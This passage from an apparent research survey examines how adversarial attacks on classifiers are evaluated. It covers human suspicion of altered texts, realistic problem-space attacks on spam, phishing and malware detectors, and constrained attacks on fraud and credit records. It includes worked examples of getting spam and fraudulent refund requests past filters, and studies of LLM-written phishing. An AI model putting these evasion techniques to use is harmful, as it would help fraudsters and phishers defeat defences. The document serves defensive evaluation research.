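Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts to cover a range of edit sizes, up to 40% of the words, rather than to match the mix of edit sizes the programs normally produce. In the first part, TextFooler had changed more than a quarter of the words on average, whereas Jin and colleagues reported 16.7% for short film reviews. The 60% suspicion rate may therefore be too high for typical output. FGA and IGA also had an advantage in the comparison, because neither changes more than 20% of the words.

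Readers suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear. The same person judged both clarity and whether the text was suspicious, so a general impression that something was wrong could have influenced both answers.

The results for grammar are harder to interpret. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammar errors don't make readers suspicious, and that readers reported more errors in texts they thought a person had written. But the questionnaire asked whether a text respected the rules of grammar, and readers suspected 44.6% of the texts under "yes" and 73.0% under "no". If "yes" meant good grammar, readers were more suspicious of texts with bad grammar, which is the opposite of the published conclusion. Swapped answers would also explain two other odd results. CLARE appears to have the most grammar errors when readers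 saw its texts alone and the fewest when they also saw the originals. Readers also seemed to report fewer errors as programs changed more words, although an automatic checker found more. The published figures don't settle whether the answers were swapped, but they are a poor reason to ignore grammar. The automatic checker can't replace readers either, since it found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while readers who saw the originals reported new errors in 40.6%.

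### Suspicion on a scale

In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) asked crowd workers to rate sentences from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the sentence and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Unlike a yes-or-no question, this scale distinguishes slight doubt from complete certainty. The workers gave about 3,700 ratings of 3,015 sentences, which were 603 sentences from Rotten Tomatoes reviews and four altered versions of each.

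| Source of the sentence | Average suspicion (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Original review | 2.05 |
| GeneticAttack | 2.23 |
| TextFooler | 2.24 |
| Pruthi, which misspells words | 2.55 |
| BAE | 2.68 |

The altered sentences averaged 2.42, so readers tended to believe that a person had written them too. Neither GeneticAttack's sentences nor TextFooler's were rated significantly differently from the originals. BAE's were the most suspicious here, but Dyrmishi and colleagues found them less suspicious than TextFooler's. Tonni and colleagues don't know why the order changed. A program whose changes are inconspicuous in one survey may not get the same result in the next.

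To compare their results with the earlier survey, Tonni and colleagues also converted their ratings into yes-or-no answers. If every rating above 1 counts as suspicion, readers suspected 71% of the altered sentences and 61% of the originals, compared with 60% and 21% in the earlier survey. If only ratings of 4 and 5 count, they suspected 27% of the altered sentences and 17% of the originals. Either way, the difference is about ten percentage points, compared with 39 in the earlier survey. The heavier edits in that survey may partly explain its larger difference.

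Readers also disagreed with one another. Three people rated each of 315 sentences, and Tonni and colleagues measured the disagreement on sentence $i$ as the average distance from the median rating $\tilde{k}_i$:

$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c=1}^{3} |k_{ic} - \tilde{k}_i|,$$

where $k_{ic}$ is the rating from reader $c$. Ratings of 1, 2 and 5 have a median of 2 and give $(1+0+3)/3 \approx 1.33$, the largest possible value. The average was 0.61, which Tonni and colleagues describe as a little under halfway between perfect agreement and maximal disagreement. A more useful comparison is with chance. If three readers had drawn their ratings at random in the overall proportions, the average would have been about 0.70. Three colleagues who were native English speakers agreed no better on a smaller sample, so careless crowd workers probably weren't the main cause. A single reader's verdict on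 a single text is therefore weak evidence that others would find it suspicious.

How suspicious a sentence seemed had almost no relationship to how similar it was to the original. Suspicion had a correlation of −0.06 with BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, and −0.09 with BERTScore. The sentences all closely resembled their originals, with BERTScores averaging about 0.985, so suspicion might depend more on similarity over a wider range. Still, at that level of similarity, tightening the similarity limit alone is unlikely to make texts look much less suspicious.

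### Predicting suspicion and limiting it

Tonni and colleagues then trained models to predict the ratings. The best one averaged the predictions of a BERT model that took the sentence as input and a second model that used 322 numerical features, including the share of words changed, the output of two grammar checkers and a suspicion score from GPT-4. The combined model's predictions had a correlation of 0.515 with the human ratings, so they accounted for about a quarter of the variation. Its typical error was slightly more than one point on the five-point scale. On BAE's sentences, the correlation was only 0.15.

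GPT-4 alone was a poor substitute for human readers and seemed better at detecting alterations than at predicting what people would suspect. It also made odd mistakes, such as giving a 4 to an unaltered review that said viewers would be left "yawning with admiration". *Q-FAKER* (2025), which describes an attack program, used the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose the more natural of two altered texts. Such a comparison can help rank programs by fluency, but it doesn't show how many people would be suspicious.

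Even an imperfect predictor of suspicion can help an attack program avoid its most suspicious sentences. Tonni and colleagues added a rule to TextFooler that rejected any version with a predicted suspicion above 2.5. They then selected 23 reviews for which the original program had produced a particularly suspicious version and the modified program a less suspicious one. Five people compared each pair and chose the version that seemed to be written by a person. The majority chose the new version in 18 of the 23 cases, and in separate ratings the average suspicion fell from 2.61 to 2.26.

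The test was small and used reviews where there was plenty of room for improvement. The judges also assessed only whether the sentences looked human, so their choices don't show that the new versions kept the meaning better. Some new versions were still clumsy, including one that began "oliveira seems to undertaken silent image representation", which three of the five judges preferred to TextFooler's original attempt.

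### Warned readers and long documents

Both surveys told readers to expect computer-altered text, which people reading a review or an email normally don't expect. In a separate survey of 750 sentences, Tonni and colleagues tested a stronger warning, telling readers that most of the sentences had been altered. The average suspicion of original sentences was 2.42, the same as for altered sentences in the main survey. The average for altered sentences rose to 2.64, and the order of the programs stayed the same. Comparisons between programs may therefore depend less on the instructions than the suspicion levels do.

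Readers are also more likely to overlook a few changed words in a long document. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) altered scientific papers to raise their scores from language models acting as reviewers. They showed 31 graduate students pairs of papers and asked which one a program had altered. Then they showed the students a single paper, told them it had been altered, and asked them to find the paragraph with the changes.

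| Program | What it changes | Chose the altered paper | Couldn't tell | Found the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 62% | 55% | 96% |
| PuncAttack | Punctuation | 88% | 41% | 69% |
| TextFooler | Words | 63% | 45% | 26% |
| BERT-Attack | Words | 50% | 72% | 8% |
| StyleAdv | Whole sentences, into a biblical style | 73% | 24% | 21% |

The shares of correct answers appear to leave out the students who couldn't tell, since some rows add up to more than 100%. If each student judged one pair per program, the 50% for BERT-Attack is based on fewer than ten answers. The differences in how often students found the paragraph are larger and based on more answers. Students who knew that a paper contained misspellings almost always found them, but they rarely found replaced words. With StyleAdv, many could tell that a paper was odd but couldn't say where.

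BERT-Attack's changes were hard to find partly because the altered text still made sense. In an example from Lin and colleagues, it replaced "implicit relation discovery" with "explicit relation discovery". Both phrases are normal in a technical paper, so a reader would have little reason to suspect a change, even though the new phrase means the opposite.

### Harmful messages and language models

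Sentiment reviews are convenient for surveys, but nobody needs to disguise a negative film review, and readers may react differently to harmful text. In an example from *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025), a classifier correctly labeled "Your observations are consistent with those of most imbeciles" as toxic, but not after "observations" was changed to "terms". The new sentence is slightly odd, but it is still an insult even if its target notices the odd wording.

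Attacks on harmful text now include paraphrasing by language models, so the older requirement that a change be imperceptible is hard to take literally. *HateBench* (2025), a benchmark for hate speech detectors, defines altered hate speech by an "imperceptible" change but also includes paraphrases by a language model. A paraphrase should be judged by how it looks to someone who has never seen the original.

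Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, come closer to that situation. They showed 70 people screenshots of emails and asked them to rate how suspicious each one was from 1 to 5, without telling them that the study was about AI. One group saw phishing emails written by language models, and the other saw real phishing emails. Both groups also saw the same ordinary office emails.

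| Group | Phishing emails | Ordinary emails |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing written by language models | 2.75 | 3.11 |
| Real phishing | 4.44 | 2.83 |

Readers found the models' phishing emails slightly less suspicious than genuine office mail and rated their language as more natural than that of real phishing emails. The models included GPT-4 and other older models, so these results don't depend on the latest systems.

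The comparison may favour the language models. The ordinary emails came from the archive of the energy company Enron, and a stranger's office mail can look odd out of context. The real phishing emails came from an industry phishing database, so presumably someone had already recognised them. The study shows that machine-written phishing can look natural, but it can't show how much suspicion an alteration adds, because the language models wrote their emails from scratch instead of altering messages that a filter had blocked.

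A recipient may trust an email that looks machine-written, since many companies send automated messages, and distrust a fluent one that gets a fact wrong. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants who knew they were judging simulated phishing found messages more credible when details about their role, colleagues and projects were accurate, but wrong details, which a fluency score wouldn't detect, could expose the deception.

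People can sometimes recognise a language model's writing even when it contains no obvious errors. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters judged whether answers to an online survey came from a language model. They agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.718), and 80% of the participants they suspected also triggered the researchers' other checks. The paper suggests that the raters did well mainly because few of the participants who used language models tried to hide it. An attacker who rewords a fake review with a chatbot may therefore avoid TextFooler's clumsy synonyms but still fail to convince readers who recognise the chatbot's style. To measure that risk, an evaluator would have to ask readers whether they believe the review, since asking only whether a computer altered it could miss it.

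## Changing a real object rather than its measured features

Many published tests change only a classifier's features, which are the numbers it computes from a message, program or network connection. They count an attack as successful when the changed numbers flip the classifier's decision, without producing an object that has those features. An attacker has to submit an actual message, program or connection, so the attack is feasible only if one exists that would produce those numbers.

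### From objects to numbers

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out this difficulty in general terms. The problem space $\mathcal{Z}$ contains real objects, such as emails, web pages and programs. The feature space $\mathcal{X}$ contains vectors of numbers. A feature mapping

$$\varphi : \mathcal{Z} \to \mathcal{X} \subseteq \mathbb{R}^n$$

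turns each object $z$ into a vector $x = \varphi(z)$, and the classifier sees only the vector. A feature-space attack adds a change $\delta$ directly to $x$. A problem-space attack changes $z$ and lets the mapping compute the new vector.

A feature vector usually can't be converted back into an object, which Pierazzi and colleagues call the inverse feature-mapping problem. One reason is that different objects can have the same vector. The spam filter in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) records only whether each word occurs in an email, so "Anna owes Ben money" and "Ben owes Anna money" get the same vector. The other reason is that some vectors don't match any object. Each entry in that filter's vectors is 0 or 1, so no email has a vector with 0.4 for the word "prize", although a mathematical search for the best change could easily produce such a vector.

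Researchers sometimes look for a real object that comes close to the altered vector. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) does this by adding whole words to spam emails, which reproduces the altered word weights only roughly. This approximation can also undo the attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) studies a classifier that rescales and pads its measurements before classifying them. A change made after those steps may not correspond to any possible measurement, and correcting it can restore the classifier's right answer.

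### An email as three counts

Suppose a spam filter reduces every email to three counts and computes a score:

$$\text{score} = 5 \times \text{words} - 10 \times \text{“thanks”} + 20 \times \text{exclamation marks}.$$

It blocks any email that scores 75 or more. The seed input is "You won a free phone! Reply YES today!" This email has eight words, no "thanks" and two exclamation marks, so its vector is $(8, 0, 2)$ and its score is 80.

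| Version | Words | "Thanks" | Exclamation marks | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed input | 8 | 0 | 2 | 80 | Blocked |
| Second count raised by 1, with no email written | 8 | 1 | 2 | 70 | Passed |
| "Thanks." added to the email | 9 | 1 | 2 | 75 | Blocked |
| "Thanks." added and "today" deleted | 8 | 1 | 2 | 70 | Passed |

The feature-space attack seems to need only one more "thanks". But "thanks" is itself a word, so adding it to the email also raises the word count, and the filter still blocks the message. Pierazzi and colleagues call such an unintended change a side-effect feature. If $T$ is the change to the real object and $\eta$ is the vector of side effects, then

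$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta.$$

Here $x = (8, 0, 2)$, $\delta = (0, 1, 0)$ and $\eta = (1, 0, 0)$, which add up to $(9, 1, 2)$. Each "thanks" should lower the score by 10, but the extra word raises it by 5. An attacker who can only add words would therefore need to add "thanks" twice.

An attacker who can also delete words can match the altered vector exactly by deleting "today", which leaves the offer intact. No edit can produce some vectors. For example, no email has the vector $(3, 5, 0)$, because a three-word email can't contain "thanks" five times.

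Side effects can also help the attacker. If this filter gave longer emails lower scores, the extra word would have helped. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that side effects can push the score either way when the altered vector only just crosses the threshold. But if the attacker has already found the best vector that the feature-space limits allow, no real object within those limits can score better.

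### When an evading vector implies a real evasion

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real evasion can exist only if an evading feature vector also exists, provided the limits on the vectors exclude nothing a real object could produce. An evading vector guarantees a real evasion only if the attacker also knows how to change real objects to produce every allowed vector exactly. This is nearly true of photographs, where an attacker can set each pixel separately. It is rarely true of software, although an attacker may be able to control some features exactly and concentrate on those.

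A feature vector can evade a detector even if no real object has those features. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that the working variants of a malicious program are discrete, and that a given detector might catch every one of them. If so, no search method can find a working variant that evades detection, however many queries it makes.

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, concludes that attack success rates measured in feature space systematically overestimate the rates that attackers could achieve. That follows if the test allows every feature vector that real objects can produce and some that they can't. A test that also limits the size of the change may instead underestimate those rates, because it excludes large changes that an attacker could make.

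Tests on feature vectors remain common, partly because they are much easier to run. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) compares how well language models and older classifiers detect network intrusions. It shifts the measurements of malicious traffic towards those of ordinary traffic and keeps the altered values within plausible limits, but acknowledges that these limits don't guarantee that a real attacker could produce the traffic.

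### Four constraints on changes to real objects

Pierazzi and colleagues ask designers of problem-space attacks to specify four kinds of constraint. In the table, $T$ is a sequence of changes and $T(z)$ is the object $z$ after those changes.

| Constraint | Formal condition | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | $T \in \mathcal{T}$ | The attacker can make every change in the sequence |
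| Preserved semantics | $[\![z]\!]^{\tau} = [\![T(z)]\!]^{\tau}$ for every test $\tau \in \Upsilon$ | The original and the altered object give the same result on every test in the suite $\Upsilon$ |
| Plausibility | $\pi(T(z)) = 1$ for every test $\pi \in \Pi$ | The altered object looks genuine to a person who inspects it |
| Robustness to preprocessing | $A(T(z)) = T(z)$ for every operation $A \in \Lambda$ | Expected cleaning steps leave the altered object as it is |

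In the email example, $\mathcal{T}$ determines whether the attacker may delete "today". The tests in $\Upsilon$ might check that the message still offers a phone and asks for a reply. $\Pi$ usually consists of human judgements, often by experts in the field, because it is hard to test automatically whether something looks genuine. $\Lambda$ contains the automatic steps that run before the classifier, such as filters that remove noise from a recording.

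Read literally, the last condition is too strict for text. A filter that converts text to lower case alters any message with a capital letter, including ones that no attacker has touched. An evaluator needs to know whether the classifier still passes the cleaned version, $A(T(z))$, even if the cleaning changed the message.

Pierazzi and colleagues applied these constraints to Android malware. Every altered app they managed to generate evaded both a well-known detector and a hardened version of it, but this 100% success rate excludes apps on which their tools failed.

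### Testing equivalence instead of proving it

The second constraint relies on tests because no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same. Suppose someone adds a long calculation to a program, followed by an instruction to delete a file. The new program behaves differently only if the calculation finishes, and no method can predict that for all programs. An evaluator can sometimes prove that two programs behave the same, but can't count on finding a proof for each altered object.

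A test suite supports the claim that two programs are equivalent only for the inputs and behaviours it covers. Suppose one program doubles a number and another squares it. Both return 0 for 0 and 4 for 2, so they would pass as equivalent if the suite tested only those inputs, even though they return 6 and 9 for 3. Similarly, a suite that checks only whether altered malware starts will pass a version that opens normally but can no longer do the harm its author intended.

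Pierazzi and colleagues ran each altered app in a simulated phone to see whether it still worked. They call this a smoke test, a basic check for serious damage, and acknowledge that it couldn't explore every path through an app. Their main argument that the apps behave as before is that they designed the changes so that behaviour couldn't be affected. This argument covers more than a few test runs can, but it holds only if the software that makes the changes follows the design. They also report that an earlier method broke most of the apps it altered, so it is still worth checking the finished object.

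A test suite can also be too strict. If a test for spam requires every link to stay identical, it will reject a version with a different link to the same page, even though that version would work just as well for the spammer. The tests in $\Upsilon$ should therefore check only the behaviour the attacker needs and allow everything else to change.

### Applying the constraints to messages

The changes an attacker can make to a text message depend on the software that carries it. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested whether changes that are invisible on the screen would survive delivery. They sent ten messages for each kind of change from one phone to an Android phone and an iPhone, using both ordinary SMS and its internet-based successor, RCS. Two of the three kinds arrived intact. The third used characters that reverse the direction of text, which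 the sender's messaging app corrupted before the message left the phone. The researchers therefore excluded this change from their threat model, although an evaluator who fed the altered text straight to a classifier would have counted it.

Preserving what a message does often means leaving certain parts unchanged. *ReinforceBug* (2021), which describes an attack program for text, notes that changing the links, addresses or organisation names in spam can change what the message does. Salman and colleagues likewise barred their programs from altering links, email addresses and phone numbers when misspelling or replacing words. These rules are easy to automate but incomplete, since a message that keeps its phone number can still fail if "call before noon" becomes "never call".

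Whether a message has to look natural depends on its reader, as with the phishing emails and insults discussed earlier, so $\Pi$ can be empty for some attacks on text.

Preprocessing for text includes replacing look-alike characters with ordinary ones, correcting spelling and separating words that have run together. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this on a phishing email about a "settlment department" and "apayment request". Basic cleaning converts the text to lower case and removes numbers, special characters and very common words. A second stage changes "apayment" to "a payment" and "settlment" to "settlement". If a classifier had missed this email only because of those errors, the second stage would give the classifier the intended words.

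They also tested how well basic cleaning alone counters DeepWordBug, the character-changing program from the earlier experiments. After cleaning, one type of classifier caught 348 of the 409 altered emails that had fooled it. A different type caught only 67 of the 423 that had fooled it. The same cleaning may therefore stop most of an attack on one classifier and have little effect on another.

The emails averaged 43 words in the first test and 31 in the second, so the two tests may have differed in more than the classifier. The published results also appear to contain a copying error, because two attack programs have identical figures against a third classifier, including the average number of queries.

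### Documents with a required syntax

Some objects must follow formal rules to be usable. Examples include documents in JSON, a common text format that stores data in named fields, and HTML, which describes the structure of web pages. An altered document must parse, meaning that software can read its structure. It must also satisfy any schema the recipient enforces, which specifies the required fields and the type of value in each. Finally, it must have the effect the attacker wants when someone uses it.

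Suppose a shop accepts refund requests as JSON and a classifier looks for fraudulent ones. A fraudster whose order arrived in perfect condition submits this request, and the classifier blocks it:

`{"order": 1042, "refund": 50, "reason": "arrived broken"}`

The schema requires numbers in the first two fields and text in the third. The table shows what the shop's software would do with four altered versions if the classifier passed them.

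| Change | Parses? | Satisfies the schema? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The closing bracket is missing | No | – | The shop can't read the request |
| The refund is "fifty" | Yes | No | The shop rejects the request |
| The refund is 5 | Yes | Yes | The shop pays 5 dollars instead of 50 |
| The reason is "damaged in the post" | Yes | Yes | The shop pays 50 dollars |

Only the last version preserves everything the fraudster wanted. The third is still fraud, so it counts as an evasion if 5 dollars is enough for the attacker, but an evaluator shouldn't report it as delivering the original payload. A schema may also miss rules that connect several fields, such as the requirement that a refund not exceed the price.

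Whether a document parses depends on the software that reads it. Most JSON parsers reject a file with a missing bracket, while web browsers repair many HTML errors and display the page anyway. An evaluator who discards every HTML page with a syntax error will therefore reject some that work. It makes more sense to open the page in an ordinary browser and try what the victim would do. If a phishing page has a form, the evaluator can fill it in with invented details and check that they reach the attacker's address, since a page can look right even when its button does nothing.

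The constraints also overlap here. In a comparison of earlier attacks, Pierazzi and colleagues use the label "plausibility" for the requirement that an altered PDF still opens, although a file can open without looking convincing to a person. They use "preserved semantics" for the check that the file still performs its malicious network activity. Making both checks matters more than how they are labeled.

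Preprocessing can remove differences in layout. For example, it can rewrite a JSON file with standard spacing and a fixed field order, so an evasion that depends on changing either one won't survive. Pierazzi and colleagues give a similar example of an attack on programs that identify the author of source code. The attack leaves spaces and tabs unchanged because anyone can standardise them.

A valid file may still describe something that couldn't happen. *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) studies a classifier used in a commercial antivirus product. The classifier's input is a JSON report of how a program behaved in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. The attacker controls the program but can't edit the report, so an evaluator who changes the report directly may describe behaviour that no working program would show. The paper avoids this by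 allowing only changes to the report that a change to the program could cause.

### The dispute over plausibility and preprocessing

In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) agree that an attacker must be able to make the changes and that the altered app must keep its intended behaviour. But they argue that plausibility and robustness to preprocessing shouldn't be strict requirements.

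According to them, earlier papers dismiss some attacks because "trivial" preprocessing would stop them, yet no machine-learning malware detector has such preprocessing, so the attacks still work. They add that this preprocessing wouldn't be trivial to build, because finding and removing code that never runs is difficult and error-prone.

On plausibility, they say that fooling a detector and fooling a human analyst are different goals, and that a malicious app may need to fool only the detector. They cite Gilmer and colleagues, who failed to find a compelling case for imperceptible changes. They also object that nobody has validated plausibility empirically. Pierazzi and colleagues assumed that their method would make the altered apps look inconspicuous, but didn't ask any analysts.

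Pierazzi and colleagues give reasons for both constraints. Attacks often rely on fragile features that preprocessing would remove, and those features are usually the first to change when developers improve a detector, so an attack that doesn't depend on them is stronger. On appearance, they note that antivirus companies often label a program malicious merely because its author has obscured the code, so someone who alters malware in bulk has a reason to keep it inconspicuous.

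The objection about preprocessing is convincing for a test of one particular system, because a detector with no cleaning step lets through attacks that such a step would stop. But the two works that Scano and colleagues cite to show that preprocessing is absent describe research detectors, so they are weak evidence about commercial products. The evidence on text is mixed. GlockApps reports that Gmail detects look-alike characters and typos. Salman and colleagues, however, found that all the messaging apps, online services and downloadable models they tested were vulnerable to altered messages, so any cleaning those systems do is evidently not enough.

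The results of Kulal and colleagues support the view that preprocessing can make detection worse. On emails from a later period, spelling correction and word splitting lowered F1 scores for six of the fifteen combinations of classifier and features (one of them negligibly), although the researchers conclude that these steps consistently improved detection. The best score was 0.866 without the steps and 0.844 with them. An evaluator therefore can't assume that every developer would add them.

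The argument against plausibility is weaker. Gilmer and colleagues' finding concerns only resemblance to an original, and they treated inputs that must look genuine as a separate case. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the 2019 paper, likewise write that altered malware does not strictly need to resemble the original. A program can look nothing like the original and still look like ordinary software. Pierazzi and colleagues list user studies of altered text and source code, so there is evidence from people about plausibility in some fields. For the altered Android apps, however, Scano and colleagues are right that a claim about what analysts would notice needs evidence from analysts.

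If antivirus software automatically flags obscured code, that check is part of the system under attack, and the evaluator should include it in the test. Human plausibility matters only when a person will inspect the object or the attacker needs a victim to trust it.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Pierazzi and colleagues want attack designers to define all four constraints, but their formal conditions allow $\Lambda$ or $\Pi$ to be empty, and their comparison includes attacks that considered no preprocessing. Later work often treats all four as required. *REPLICANT* (2026), for example, presents them as criteria that problem-space attacks must meet.

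A better rule is to take both sets from the threat model. The evaluator includes the preprocessing that the target system uses and the human checks that the object will face, and states when there are none. The evaluator can report results against possible future defences separately. If 400 of 900 altered messages pass a filter today and 100 would still pass after spelling correction, the success rate against the current filter is 44%. The estimated rate would be 11% if the filter's developers added spelling correction and the attacker didn't adapt.

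## Valid changes to tables and transaction records

Rules that connect several fields, such as the limit on a refund, matter even more in fraud detection, where a classifier usually processes each payment or application as one row of a table. An attack program can write any number into any cell, so the evaluator has to decide whether a real payment could have produced the altered row.

### Four ways for a record to be impossible

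Suppose a fraudster has taken over a customer's bank account and tries to send 900 dollars to an account they control. The bank charges a 1% fee, and its classifier blocks this record:

| Opening balance | Payment | Fee | Closing balance | Channel | Age of recipient's account (whole years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 9 | 91 | Web | 0 |

*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four kinds of constraint on changes to a record. The table shows how they apply to the payment.

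| Constraint | A change that breaks it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mutability: which fields the attacker can change | Opening balance of 5,000 and closing balance of 4,091 | The fraudster can't edit the victim's balance |
| Type: what kind of value a field holds | Recipient's account is 0.5 years old | The bank records whole years |
| Range: the lowest and highest allowed values | Payment of −900 | A payment must be positive |
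| Relation: how fields depend on one another | Payment of 700, with nothing else changed | The fee should be 7 and the closing balance 293 |

Some fields can change in only one direction. For example, a fraudster can wait for the recipient's account to get older but can't make it younger. The rule language of Simonetto and colleagues can refer to a field's original value, so an evaluator can require the new age to be no lower than the original.

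Many published attacks check only some of these constraints. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies that introduced or applied attacks on classifiers of tabular data, and found that 44 considered feasibility in some form. Types and ranges, which the review counts together, appeared in 38 studies, mutability in 33 and relations between fields in 28. Only 13 covered all three. Relations are the hardest to enforce, and a program that ignores them could count the 700-dollar payment in the table as a success.

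### Costly and conspicuous changes

Whether a field is fixed can depend on how much the attacker can spend. The fraudster can't overwrite the opening balance, but could raise it to 5,000 dollars by paying 4,000 dollars into the victim's account. Doing so could cost the fraudster that money, because the bank may freeze the account before the fraudster gets it back.

An attacker can cheaply make nine payments of 100 dollars within a minute. Each record satisfies every rule, and a classifier that checks one payment at a time may pass all nine, but an investigator who sees them together would probably be suspicious.

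An evaluator should exclude impossible records and count costly ones only if the attacker could afford them and still profit. Conspicuous records should count unless a person or another check would stop them in time. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, only 11 of the 53 studies considered whether altered records look plausible, and those 11 defined plausibility very differently. One of them, a 2021 study of fraud detection by Cartella and colleagues, measured the size of a change partly by how likely a person is to inspect the altered fields.

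### Penalties and repairs

An attack program must measure how badly a record breaks a rule, as well as check whether it does. Simonetto and colleagues therefore turn each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation.

| Rule | Penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $a \le b$ | $\max(0, a - b)$ | 9 open accounts out of 7 in total: $\max(0, 9 - 7) = 2$ |
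| $a = b$ | $\lvert a - b \rvert$ | Fee of 9 that should be 7: $\lvert 9 - 7 \rvert = 2$ |
| $a$ is one of several values | Distance to the nearest allowed value | Account age of 0.5 years: 0.5 |
| Two rules must both hold | Sum of the two penalties | Both of the first two violations: $2 + 2 = 4$ |
| At least one of two rules must hold | Smaller of the two penalties | Penalties of 2 and 5: 2 |

The first example comes from credit data, where an applicant's open accounts can't outnumber their total accounts.

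A search then tries to increase the classifier's error while keeping the penalties low. If $\ell(h(x'), y)$ is the error of classifier $h$ on an altered record $x'$ whose correct label is $y$, the program maximises

$$\ell(h(x'), y) - \sum_i \text{penalty}(x', \omega_i),$$

where each $\omega_i$ is one rule. The sum alone doesn't guarantee a valid record, because the search may accept a small violation in return for a larger error. Simonetto and colleagues therefore check every rule at the end and count a record that breaks any of them as a failed attack. The units matter too. Unless the program rescales the fields, a violation measured in cents gets a penalty 100 times as large as the same violation in dollars.

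Suppose the search lowers the payment from 900 to 700 dollars and leaves the other fields alone. The fee should now be 7, so the fee rule has a penalty of 2. The closing balance should equal the opening balance minus payment and fee, so its rule has a penalty of

$$|91 - (1000 - 700 - 9)| = 200.$$

Calculating the right values and inserting them is quicker than searching until both penalties disappear. The order of these repairs matters because the closing balance depends on the fee. If the program first corrects the fee to 7, it then calculates a closing balance of 293, and both rules hold. If it starts with the closing balance, it inserts 291, which is wrong by 2 dollars once the fee is corrected.

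Simonetto and colleagues repair only rules that set one field equal to an expression, to avoid a cycle in which each repair breaks another rule. If a record lists 9 open accounts but only 7 accounts in total, a program would have to choose between lowering the 9 and raising the 7. Either change could break another rule, such as one for the ratio of open to total accounts.

A real fraudster wouldn't have to repair the balance, because the bank's software calculates it. The repair makes the altered row match what the bank would have recorded. It also changes what the classifier receives, so a payment that passed before the repair may not pass afterwards. Other fields come from the person who fills in a form, and breaking a rule in one of them can expose the attacker. Simonetto and colleagues assume that the system quarantines a record that breaks a rule and returns a rejection.

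### Constrained Adaptive Attack

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) combines two searches. The first, CAPGD, follows the gradient of the classifier's error minus the penalties, so it needs access to the model's internals. It repairs the record after every step and takes smaller steps when progress stalls. It runs once from the original record and once from a random point nearby, in case every promising change near the original breaks a rule.

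The second search, MOEVA, runs only if CAPGD fails on a record. Like GeneticAttack, it recombines the best versions over many rounds. It uses the classifier's output probabilities but not its internals, and it simultaneously optimizes for a wrong decision, low penalties and a small distance from the original.

The researchers tested five types of neural network on four datasets, two of which concern misuse. They attacked only records from the class that matters most in each dataset, such as phishing addresses and rejected loan applications. They counted an altered record as correctly classified if it broke a rule. The ranges below cover the five networks.

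| Dataset | Rules | Correct before the attack | Correct after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing web addresses | 14 | 92.5–94.4% | 8.9–58.0% |
| Traffic from hijacked computers (botnets) | 360 | 95.1–97.8% | 0.0–95.3% |
| Loan applications | 10 | 66.4–69.5% | 0.0–53.6% |
| Survival in intensive care | 30 | 72.3–79.7% | 5.3–63.8% |

On phishing, the most vulnerable network's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 8.9%, an attack success rate of about 90%. A long list of rules therefore doesn't make a classifier safe, although the 360 rules for botnet traffic stopped CAPGD completely. Only MOEVA succeeded there, and it needed a longer search. One network still classified 94.0% of the botnet records correctly after 100 rounds, but fewer than 40% after 200 and none after 1,000. Two other networks resisted the attack throughout.

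In the 2023 version of the work, each round of the search generated 100 variants of a record, so 1,000 rounds would take 100,000 queries per record. A fraudster who had to send a real payment for each query, and who learned only whether it went through, couldn't run this search against a bank.

The two versions also suggest how much the repair step matters. Both tested an older gradient attack, CPGD, against what appear to be the same networks. One phishing classifier's accuracy after this attack was 21.7% in the 2023 paper and 92.8% in the 2024 paper, although its accuracy before the attack and its result against MOEVA were identical. The 2023 paper describes CPGD with a repair after every step, while the 2024 paper presents repair as a new feature of CAPGD, so the later test probably ran CPGD without it. If so, an evaluator who used the unrepaired attack would have wrongly concluded that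 a very weak classifier was robust.

### CaFA learns the rules from data

Someone has to write the rules that these attacks use. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, describe a system that finds relations between fields automatically and still takes types and ranges from whoever designed the table. It works in three stages:

1. A mining program looks for combinations of values that almost never occur together in the training data. It tolerates violations of up to 1%, so that one malformed record doesn't eliminate a useful rule.
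2. A gradient search changes the record while respecting data types. It rounds whole numbers, chooses exactly one category for each categorical field and limits each numerical change to 1/30 of the field's range. To keep the number of changed fields small, it repeatedly freezes the least useful change and tries again.
3. If the result breaks any mined rules, a solver (a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions) looks for the smallest number of fields it can refill to make the record obey them all. It may refill up to half the fields.

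The mined rules are denial constraints, which state what can't be true of a pair of records. In the bank example, one such rule might be that no payment is larger than another yet has a smaller fee. With $x$ and $x'$ as any two payments, this is

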